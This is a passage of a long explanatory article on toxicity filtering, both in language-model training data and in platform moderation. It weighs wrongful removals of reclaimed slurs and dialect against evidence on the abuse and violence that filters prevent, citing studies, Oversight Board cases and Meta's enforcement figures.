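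Filtering also made the models a little worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 1.2 percent on average at a threshold of 0.7 and 2.7 percent at 0.3. The researchers point out that having less text could cause this. But the amount of text isn't the only factor, because removing the 8 percent of pages that Perspective rated least toxic improved the answers by 1.7 percent.

One reason may be that toxic text is often good by other standards. The books in the Pile had more profanity and sexual content than the rest of the dataset, and were also among the best written. When Longpre and colleagues instead used a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia and books, the models answered questions better but also produced more toxic text.

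The study doesn't report results by dialect, so it doesn't show how the list affected the models' understanding of African American English. Researchers could test this with an experiment that is simple by today's standards, training one model on each version of C4 and comparing them on conversations that native speakers have recorded and checked.

### Putting toxic text back

If filters make models worse at recognizing abuse, perhaps developers should leave the abuse in the training data and deal with it later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25 percent.

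Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some concepts overlap. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

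Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions, each with length 1. A value of 0 means a concept shares its direction with no other concept, and 1 means it shares its direction completely with another. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from informal speech.

Li and colleagues trained a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, giving one set of concepts less training data than the others. Those concepts were more entangled, and became less so as their share of the data grew. This suggests that a model trained on little toxic text will represent toxicity less distinctly.

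The larger models partly behaved as the theory predicts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected toxicity better when the models had been trained with 4chan, by about one percentage point on average. Without intervention, the models also became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts the activity of 30 selected parts of the network away from the toxic direction while the model is writing. With strong steering, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan produced less toxic output than models trained with none. Beyond that amount, toxicity rose again, and the researchers don't recommend a share as high as 25 percent.

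This is a good argument against aiming for a corpus with no toxic text, but a weaker one for adding 4chan. The models were tiny by current standards, and steering is less common in commercial products than the refusal training chatbots usually get. Anyone with the weights can also turn the steering off, which leaves a more toxic model than if the developers had used C4 alone.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the harmless pages that word lists remove. A model can learn from 4chan posts what contempt for gay people looks like, but not how a lesbian uses "dyke" among friends. If Li and colleagues are right about entanglement, though, a model would need plenty of examples of each to tell them apart, and the C4 list removes both.

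### Why weapons knowledge is different

Developers also filter training data to keep models from learning how to make weapons, and here the results look better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models didn't learn the missing material even after further training on 300 million tokens of it, and the filtering didn't harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

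Filtering out offensive words removes more useful text than filtering out instructions for growing a pathogen. Those instructions are concentrated in a small number of technical documents, and few people need them. Offensive words are spread through novels, court records, song lyrics and ordinary conversation, which is why the C4 list removed a fifth of the text.

Filters for weapons information and filters for abusive language also aim at different things. Making a pathogen takes knowledge that is hard to come by, so a model without it can't help much, and that ignorance provides most of the protection. Insulting someone takes almost no knowledge, so a model that has never seen a slur can still be cruel in plain English. But it will be worse at noticing when somebody else uses the slur, which removes part of the defense against abuse.

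Filters also harm different people depending on what they remove. A biologist who gets a poor answer about a virus can look it up in a journal. The people harmed by an offensive-word filter are often those whose ordinary speech contains the words, and the harm recurs whenever they use the model.

Toxicity filters could usefully copy one feature of the weapons filter. O'Brien and colleagues also used a word list, but only to pick out suspicious documents, which a classifier then checked. A similar check on C4 could have saved the articles on same-sex marriage. It would have helped less with African American English if the classifier had the usual bias against it.

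Another possibility is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering weakened the models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. For offensive language, a developer could let the model read a slur in context but never train it to produce the word. The model would still learn from the rest of the page, including the grammar and the story. We can't tell from an experiment on medicine whether it would also learn what the slur means to the people who use it.

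## Wrongful removals on live platforms

Researchers who run a filter on a collection of posts learn how that filter behaves, but not which posts users lose on a real site. Software, user reports and paid reviewers all influence what a site removes, and only the company has the full records. Outsiders mostly depend on surveys, rare access to a platform's data, and public disputes.

### What users say they have lost

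Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Twenty-nine percent had lost content and 12 percent had lost an account. These percentages don't apply to Americans in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited many transgender people and members of ethnic minorities.

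Forty-six percent of transgender participants had lost content, compared with 26 percent of cisgender participants. The figure was 34 percent for conservatives and 25 percent for moderates. Black participants were not significantly more likely than white participants to have lost content, but 16 percent of them had lost an account, compared with 10 percent of white participants.

The researchers then analyzed longer answers from 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black and had experienced a removal. The table shows what share of each group described losing each kind of content. Some belong to more than one group, including 20 who were both Black and conservative.

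| Content removed | Conservative | Transgender | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Removed as "adult" although the site allowed it | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| Slurs used about oneself | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black people mostly lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a gray area. One conservative wrote "I hate LGBT". A transgender participant's coming-out post disappeared within an hour, and another participant lost cat videos that the site had classed as sexual.

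Haimson and colleagues couldn't see the posts, so they relied on participants' descriptions. They also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which matters because their main finding is that one political side mostly deserved its removals. "I hate LGBT" is an easy case, but "Men are trash" is harder to judge because a participant posted it about their own sexual assault. They treat such posts as a gray area, though the removal may simply have followed Facebook's rules, which prohibited attacks on people because of their sex.

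The survey also had no question about how often people posted, and people who post more have more posts that can be removed. Not every removal came from a company's filter, since participants blamed a volunteer moderator or group administrator for about 23 percent of the content removals.

Only three of the 207 participants mentioned losing a post because of a slur they had used about themselves. This suggests that reclaimed slurs account for a small share of the posts these groups lose, and that nudity rules and arguments about race and gender account for more. The survey provides little evidence about African American English, because a user whose post a filter removed for its dialect would probably never learn that this was the reason.

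Haimson and colleagues recount a report that Facebook researchers tested a proposed automated system for Instagram in 2019 and found that it would disable Black users' accounts 50 percent more often than white users'. The researchers' superiors halted the work, and the company later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias. The 50 percent figure doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules, which Facebook could have checked in its own records.

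### When people describe racism they have experienced

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024) tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, on real posts from a neighborhood social media platform. Both the algorithms and human users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a thesis on the same research, explains that the comparison was with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race.

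This comparison is better than those in most studies of real posts because both sets of posts are complaints. If the algorithms reacted only to a negative tone, they would have flagged both about equally. But someone describing a racist incident may have to name a race or repeat an insult, and either can raise a toxicity score. The results show that people who report racism are at a disadvantage, but not whether the algorithms react to the subject or to particular words. The flags also show what a platform would remove if it relied on the algorithms, not what this one removed.

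Wrongful flags may affect people other than a post's author. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who witnessed this kind of suppression viewed the community and their place in it more negatively. Lee adds that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform.

The researchers then reworded the platform's guideline, and people across the political spectrum became less likely to silence such posts. As in the 2019 labeling experiment, a few words of instruction changed people's judgments. A platform that rewords its guideline should check that users still report real abuse. The new wording may not have the same effect on software. A classifier doesn't take guidelines as input, and a guard model may just become more lenient overall, as ShieldGemma did.

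### Five reviewers and one Arabic post

The most detailed public records of individual mistakes come from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's ruling on a post is binding, but Meta can reject its wider recommendations.

Meta bans slurs but allows people to use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if their intention is clear. It kept this exception when it loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. Meta also allows people to quote hate speech to condemn it.

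To enforce the ban, Meta keeps a separate list of slurs for each market, defined as a combination of country and language or dialect. Checking a post against a list is easy, but deciding whether an exception applies requires someone to work out what the speaker meant. The policy requires users to make their intention clear, and in 2021 Meta warned in it that it might remove a post if the intention was unclear.

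The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes a post that Instagram wrongly removed even though its author had explained its purpose. In November 2021, an account about queer life in Arab culture posted a set of pictures, each showing a word used to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the author wrote that they had been abused with one of these words, didn't condone using them, and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

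Within three hours, users had reported the post for nudity and for sexual solicitation. One reviewer left it up, and another removed it as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third reviewer restored it. Another user then reported it as hate speech, and a fourth reviewer removed it. The author appealed again, and a fifth reviewer upheld the removal.

All five reviewers were people fluent in Arabic, so software can't be to blame for their verdicts. The post's caption stated its purpose in two languages, so it wasn't unusually hard to judge. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because it didn't require reviewers to record their reasons. The Board suspected that the reviewers' guidance was inadequate. It was available only in English, which Meta defended on the grounds that all its reviewers were also fluent in English.

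Meta restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Oversight Board points out that employees are less likely to come across posts in other languages, or posts by groups with few members at Meta. After the Board took up the case, Meta removed "zamel" from its Arabic slur list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in northwest Africa.

Repeated reports probably made the outcome worse. The author complained that homophobic trolls often mass-reported the account's posts. If each review independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the post has a 90 percent chance of surviving one review but only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. People who want to silence an account can therefore exploit even fairly reliable reviewers.

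### Later posts that the rules allowed

The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) concerned a performer who posted a video from a drag show and called themself a "faggy martyr" in the caption. Meta removed the post, then restored it after the Board asked about it. The performer told the Board that the post helped them get bookings, so people whose posts are wrongly removed can lose income as well as an audience.

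In September 2025, a Brazilian woman posted nine images on Instagram about older lesbians whose families had described their partners as close friends. Two contained "sapatão", a Portuguese slur for lesbians. The Advocate quotes the phrase "Toda sapatão é uma potência" and translates it as "Every dyke is a force". According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

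Word matching on that image alone can't explain the removal. Meta's system or a reviewer may have connected the slur to the wrong image. In an earlier case about a protest poem in Argentina, the Board found that reviewers had misunderstood a post because their software didn't show them the whole set of images. Instagram also couldn't remove a single picture from a set at the time, so it removed every picture in the Arabic post because of a mistake about one word.

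The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts, which users had published between April and November 2025:

- **Greece:** A drag queen and transgender guest on a podcast described their own walk, dress and behavior with a Greek word equivalent to the f-word.
- **Germany:** A man filming himself in Berlin joked in Turkish that he was shocking the city's Turks, and called himself a Turkish equivalent of the same slur.
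- **Ecuador:** Someone commenting on a photo of a singer's band called another user "my cholo". The word can be an insult to Indigenous and mestizo people, but Ecuadorians also use it affectionately.
- **United States:** In a rap battle, a Black rapper repeated the n-word, and a white rapper answered with the same sequence but replaced it with "cracker".
- **India:** A Hindi video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary who fought British rule. "Chamar" is a caste name that people have used as an insult to Dalits, and many Dalits now use it with pride.

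Meta admits in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), its short response to the decision, that all five removals were wrong. It restored the content after the Board brought the cases to its attention.

The Indian case resembles the Pentagon's flagging of the Enola Gay because the listed word is part of a man's name, so anyone who tells his story has to use it. A filter or reviewer that treats each use as an attack will remove his biography along with the insults. In the appeal, the user complained that mainstream history had often left out Dalit heroes.

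The comment from Ecuador shows a weakness in Meta's rule. The exception for slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" fits people who proudly describe themselves, but it less clearly covers an affectionate word for a friend, which Jeshion calls insular reclamation. Meta decided that "my cholo" was allowed because the context was positive, but a reviewer who applied the published rule literally could easily have removed it. Meta could fix this by stating that friendly use is allowed, although reviewers would still have to recognize it.

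### Was it a machine or a person?

The Oversight Board doesn't state whether software or people removed the five posts, and the details allow only limited guesses. In the video from Berlin, the slur was spoken, and the caption, at least in translation, contained no slur. A simple check of the caption would have missed it, so either Meta's software analyzed the audio or somebody watched the video.

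According to a 2025 Meta report quoted by the Oversight Board, the company was also relying more on user reports and less on automatic detection to find many types of violation, including hateful conduct. This should reduce mistakes by software that searches for slurs. But it gives more influence to users, who can report posts they dislike or organize against an account, as the trolls apparently did with the Arabic account. The research on the neighborhood platform also found that people disproportionately flag descriptions of racism.

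Language is another likely cause, since only one of the five posts was in English. The user in Berlin was speaking Turkish, so it is unclear whether reviewers for Turkey or for Germany should have judged the video, and under which slur list. In the Arabic case, Meta told the Board that it assigned posts to markets by combining signals such as location, language and dialect. The Board could not tell how this worked, or whether a word on one market's list could lead Meta to remove a post elsewhere.

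### What the cases can't tell us

The Board's cases prove that Meta makes this kind of mistake in several languages and continued to do so after the 2022 decision, but they can't show how often. A case reaches the Board only if a user appeals, and the Board then examines a tiny number, which it picks to illustrate problems. The Board grouped the five posts of June 2026 because they all contain reclaimed slurs or similar uses, so Meta's mistakes on all five don't imply a 100 percent error rate.

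The cases also don't show that Meta removes too much overall. In the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta had wrongly left up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys.

To calculate a false positive rate for reclaimed slurs, someone would have to draw a random sample of harmless posts that contain them, including posts Meta left alone, and count how many Meta removed. Meta could do this with its own records. In a case about Indigenous art, the Board recommended something similar, that Meta measure its accuracy on posts that fall under the exceptions. Meta objected that its policies didn't define suitable categories and that it had no easy way to find a sample. The Board thought Meta could overcome both problems.

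Meta later assessed its accuracy and gave the Oversight Board figures on the precision of its hate speech enforcement, and the Board now counts that recommendation as implemented. But precision normally means the share of removals that are correct, and a figure for the whole policy can hide frequent mistakes on one kind of post. If Meta removed 10,000 posts and 9,000 of the removals were correct, its precision would be 90 percent, even if 200 of the removed posts contained reclaimed slurs and all 200 were removed by mistake.

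In September 2024, the Board made a broader request. It wanted Meta to publish its internal audits of both human reviewers and automated systems, in a form that would allow comparisons between languages and regions. Such figures would help separate human from machine error, which individual cases rarely do. Meta's response has changed several times:

- It first agreed in part, offering to share global accuracy data with the Board confidentially.
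- In its report on the first half of 2025, it postponed the assessment until it had finished changing how it enforces its rules.
- In its report on the second half of 2025, it announced the first version of a new system for measuring accuracy and promised to share data "as the new system matures".

As of the June 2026 decision, Meta had not shared the data. Figures from a system that Meta was replacing would soon be out of date, which is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but Meta is likely to keep changing its system and could always give the same reason. Meta does publish narrower measurements. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) reports that the rate at which the company notifies users when it restricts a post at a government's request rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram in a year.

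### Handing the reviews to AI

Meta is now moving much of this work from people to language models. The company says AI already did half of its content review in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year. This target is narrower than either headline suggests because it covers only some formats and measures review work rather than staff.

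Critics expect the change to hurt users outside the West most. In *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, APC, an international network of civil society groups, points out that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse. APC argues that past moderation failures in poorer countries have allowed online abuse to turn into persecution offline. This warning is mainly about missed abuse, but losing local knowledge could also lead to more wrongful removals.

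The human reviewers AI is replacing don't set a very high standard. Three of the five reviewers of the Arabic post got it wrong despite speaking the language and having an explanation in front of them. A language model could read the whole caption every time, consider all the images together, and save its stated reasons, though these don't always reflect how it reached a verdict. Clear instructions can also help, as they did when Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4.

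The systems did little better than random guessing in the studies by Chance and Chang on the n-word and by Sabadin and colleagues on Arabic. Meta may use better models, so these results don't predict how its system will perform. But they show that Meta should measure accuracy in each language before it removes the human reviewers, and keep some of those reviewers' decisions for comparison.

AI review could also make appeals less useful, because a model that reviews its own decision using the same information will usually repeat its mistake. By contrast, if human reviewers wrongly removed 30 percent of harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, and their mistakes were independent, a different reviewer would restore about 70 of every 100 wrongly removed posts on appeal. In practice the figure would be lower, because some posts confuse most people.

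An appeal to the same model can help if the author supplies something new, such as "I'm describing myself" or "he's a friend of mine". The Oversight Board has recommended letting users indicate in an appeal that an exception applies, and Meta has introduced a feature that lets them add context. The Board considers this only a partial fix because Meta hasn't told it which countries and languages have the feature. An abuser can also lie about being a friend, so somebody has to check the claim.

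For that reason, the Board also asked Meta to prioritize human review of appeals based on exceptions. In its report on the first half of 2025, Meta replied that it was still assessing whether this was feasible. If AI handles most routine reviews, Meta should be able to assign more people to these appeals, but the cuts to its teams may leave fewer people available.

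## What filters prevent, and for whom

Whether a filter's mistakes are worth accepting depends on how much harm it prevents. Prevented harm is harder to measure than wrongful flags because nobody can observe what people would have posted, read or done without the filter. Researchers have estimated it with experiments and by studying what happened when a platform or government changed its rules.

### Deleting, hiding and asking people to reconsider

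Facebook scores comments for how likely they are to break its rule against violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold unless readers choose to see all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns their authors, and it suspends repeat offenders for a day. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds to study 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Comments just above a threshold are much like those just below it, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to Facebook's action.

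The thresholds didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, since Facebook could also delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reported it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behavior at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and led to 0.1 fewer violations, each deletion would have prevented 0.2 violations.

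In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95. Threads just below the deletion threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. Most of the reduction came from people other than the author of the deleted comment. First-time offenders also had about half as many comments hidden or deleted in the following week, and this effect lasted at least four weeks. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect in threads of any length.

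One of the three researchers worked at Meta. The study counts only the violations that Facebook's systems caught, so someone who learned to disguise threats would appear to have reformed. Deletion also led first-time offenders to write 4.6 fewer posts and comments in the following week, compared with a usual 13, though the drop faded within a month. Some of the deleted comments were probably harmless, and the people who wrote them may have posted less too.

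In two trials on the neighborhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, hiding offensive text also didn't lead people to visit more, post more or write less offensive text. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that the first trial hid comments only after a user had reported them, which reduced views of offensive comments by 12 percent. The second used Perspective to score text as soon as users posted it, and hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent and views of offensive comments by about 70 percent.

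Grüning and Katsaros think hiding fails to change behavior because users don't know their content has been hidden. The Facebook results fit that explanation, since only deletion came with a warning. But only about one in every 1,700 posts viewed by the second trial's control group was offensive, so removing nearly all offensive posts hardly changed what people read. The result may not apply to sites with more abuse.

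*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week Twitter trial with 219,052 users who had written a reply that the platform's classifier rated offensive. Before posting, half of them saw a prompt that asked them to reconsider and let them edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. This half posted 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the other half, and about as many replies overall.

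Users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, canceled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. The researchers, who all worked for Twitter at the time, read 100 of the revised replies. Thirty-seven had become less offensive, 3 had become more offensive, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so part of the improvement may come from disguised swearing that it no longer recognized.

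The effect is modest, but a mistake also does little harm, because a user whose harmless reply triggers the prompt can still send it. The harm would add up for speakers of African American English if the classifier kept flagging their ordinary speech as offensive.

### What readers gain and lose

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues had 742 people install a browser extension, which let the researchers work without a platform's cooperation. For six weeks, the extension filtered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group of these people, hiding any text that Detoxify scored above 0.3. This strict filter removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen, and it would have hidden the harmless "Cant fuhgit you" from the test by Resende and colleagues.

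The average toxicity of what users in this group posted also fell, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. The extension removed far more of what people read than the Nextdoor trials did, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The fall may partly reflect fewer opportunities to join arguments, but that still benefits the people these users would have argued with.

The extension also reduced time spent on Facebook by 9 percent and the number of ads people saw there by 27 percent, while time on other sites, such as Reddit, rose. A platform that filters more strictly may therefore lose money, so the amount of filtering a company chooses may not be the amount its users need.

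In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers compared hateful posts with posts that merely contained swearing. Participants found hateful posts less entertaining than similar neutral ones, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read others like them. They found posts with swearing more entertaining than the neutral versions and didn't ask for more money to read others like them. A filter that scores hatred and swearing together as toxicity will therefore remove some text that readers dislike and some that they enjoy.

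A later experiment found that strict filtering can make readers feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide text that Perspective scored above 0.33. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding a similar amount of text at random had no such effect, so gaps in the feed don't explain the result. The researchers suggest loneliness as the cause, because much of the hidden text came from people's own social circles.

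The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropping out was unrelated to which group they were in. More importantly, the result is an average over social media users in general. A person who misses a friend's angry post about politics is in a different position from one who no longer receives slurs from strangers. The researchers warn against concluding that moderation is harmful, partly because hateful posts can hurt people who never read them.

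### Germany's law and attacks on refugees

The best evidence on such people comes from Germany, where a 2017 law, the NetzDG, threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. Penalties began in January 2018. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied the law's effect on tweets about refugees and on attacks against refugees.

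After the law took effect, the average toxicity of refugee-related tweets fell by 19 percent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before, relative to other users. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by about 5 percent. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because people whose tweets are unusually toxic in one period tend to write milder ones in the next, with or without a law. Selecting people by the party they follow mostly avoids this problem. The data also include only tweets that were still online, so part of the fall is due to removals rather than to users writing more politely.

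To measure offline effects, the researchers compared towns with many and few AfD followers on Facebook. Both groups of towns had followed similar trends before the law. After it, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 percent for each additional standard deviation in followers per resident. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Social media users' attitudes to refugees didn't improve. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organize without making people less hostile.

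The one percent effect is small, but it comes from comparing towns, so it leaves out any effect the law had everywhere. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries whose hate crime figures had followed a similar path, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. That figure is less certain, because countries record such crimes differently and a change in recording could look like a change in violence.

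The law changed how hard platforms tried to remove hate, not the threshold of a particular filter, so the study shows that removal can prevent violence but not that a stricter toxicity classifier would prevent more. The study also didn't count wrongful removals, although it found no increase in complaints about censorship. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers, argues for narrow rules based on existing law and suggests that language models could soften hateful posts instead of removing them. A model that can't recognize a reclaimed slur would soften that too, and change the meaning of the post.

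### What happened when Meta removed less

In January 2025, Meta did the opposite and began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, while still searching automatically for illegal and severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta turned off some error-prone systems, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

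By the end of March 2025, the number of mistakes in the US had halved. By the summer it had fallen by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In the third quarter, more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram were correct worldwide, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, the figures were about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

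Critics replied that a company that removes less will naturally make fewer mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights group, attributed the fall in mistakes partly to Meta looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, pointed to a steep drop in Meta's action against bullying.

Meta's own figures support them. Suppose that 15 of every 100 removals in the US were mistakes before the change. A 75 percent fall leaves about 4. If those 4 are 10 percent of all removals, Meta now removes about 38 posts for every 100 it removed before, about 34 of them correctly, down from 85. It would have avoided 11 mistakes by giving up 51 correct removals. The estimate is rough because it applies a worldwide figure to the US. Across Meta's range of one to two mistakes in ten removals, it would have given up about two to nine correct removals for each mistake avoided. Some of the posts it no longer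 removes may also comply with the looser hate speech rules that it introduced at the same time.

It is harder to establish whether users then saw more abuse. Meta measures prevalence, the share of views that are of content breaking its rules. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter. Even so, the early 2025 level was about half the 2021 level of 0.14–0.15 percent (Reuters, 2021).

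Violent and graphic content increased much more. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | n/a |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher, no figure given | Changes to reduce mistakes |
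| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share of graphic content roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta twice attributed part of the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. But the third-quarter rise came largely from a change in measurement, so nobody outside the company can say how much more violence users saw. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with older ones. Graphic content isn't always abuse, and some of it is probably footage that witnesses posted to document a war.

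The bullying and hate speech figures have a different weakness. They measure only the prevalence of content that breaks Meta's rules, so they leave out insults that its looser rules now allow, even though the targets still read them.

User surveys could provide an independent check, but the three available ones came before Meta's change in January 2025. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and has an interest in drawing attention to online hate, found in 2022 that 40 percent of Americans had experienced online harassment, according to Jiménez Durán and colleagues. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, found 41 percent in 2020, according to Katsaros and colleagues, so the League's interest doesn't seem to have inflated its figure. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that in the League's 2024 survey, a majority of users had been harassed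 at some point. An increase in later surveys wouldn't prove much, because the share of people who have ever been harassed can hardly fall, and people may report more harassment after hearing in the news that a platform has become less safe.

### The case for stricter enforcement

Organizations that monitor online hate think platforms remove too little. HateAid, a group that campaigns against online hate, examined how large platforms applied the EU's Digital Services Act between April 2024 and July 2025 and found that they failed to remove much of the content people reported. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that platforms monitored under an EU code of conduct removed 60.6 percent of reported hate in 2025, down from about 64 percent in 2022. Not everything people report is illegal, so neither finding shows what share of illegal content platforms miss. The fall in the EU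 figure is also small enough that it could reflect a different selection of reports.

CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, makes a more specific argument in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment it submitted to the Oversight Board. The comment describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned with "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers.

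CyberWell, which itself develops AI tools for online safety, chose its examples to make a case, so they can't show how often such posts stay up. But they do show why a stricter filter isn't the same as a lower threshold. The caption contains no slur, and a toxicity classifier might score it near zero. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would first remove posts that quote hatred to condemn it, as would also happen with politely worded atrocity denial. CyberWell wants a system that can interpret coded language, and such a system might also interpret a historian's quotation correctly.

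Loosening a filter can also hurt the people it wrongly flags, because many of them are targets of abuse. With the policy line that made ShieldGemma more lenient overall, Black users would have kept more of their own posts but received more insults. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services found both wrongful flags and missed hate affecting LGBTQ people.

When abuse drives people off a site, the posts they would have written are lost, and counts of wrongful removals don't include those posts. Some evidence suggests that moderation keeps such people on a site or brings them back. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the German law raised the number of users on the platforms it covered by 8 percent, relative to other platforms and countries. They can't tell who the new users were. One plausible explanation is that these people had been avoiding hate, but there may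 be others.

### How bad must a missed threat be?

An operator who has to choose a threshold can compare the two kinds of harm directly. Suppose that the filter from the earlier example, which caught 90 of the 100 harmful posts among 10,000 and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, was using a strict threshold. At a lenient threshold, it catches 70 and wrongly removes 1 percent. The strict threshold therefore stops 20 more harmful posts and removes 396 more harmless ones. It is worth using only if

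harm of a missed post ÷ harm of a wrongful removal > 396 ÷ 20, or about 20

The ratio depends on how much abuse there is and how accurately the filter classifies the speakers' language. The table repeats the calculation for groups that receive three times as much abuse, groups whose harmless posts the filter removes twice as often, and groups for which both are true.

| Conversations among | Extra harmful posts stopped | Extra harmless posts removed | A missed post must be at least this many times as bad |
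|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 20 | 396 | 20 |
| A group the filter misreads twice as often | 20 | 792 | 40 |
| A group that receives three times the abuse | 60 | 388 | 6 |
| A group with both problems | 60 | 776 | 13 |

An ordinary insult is hardly 6 times as bad as the wrongful removal of a harmless post, so the lenient threshold is better for insults in every row. A credible threat to kill someone is surely more than 40 times as bad, so the strict threshold is better for such threats in every row. A slur aimed at a particular person is harder to judge. If it is 10 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the strict threshold is right for a group that receives three times the abuse, but not if the filter also misreads that group's speech. A group whose speech is misread can therefore lose both harmless posts and protection that would otherwise have been worth having.

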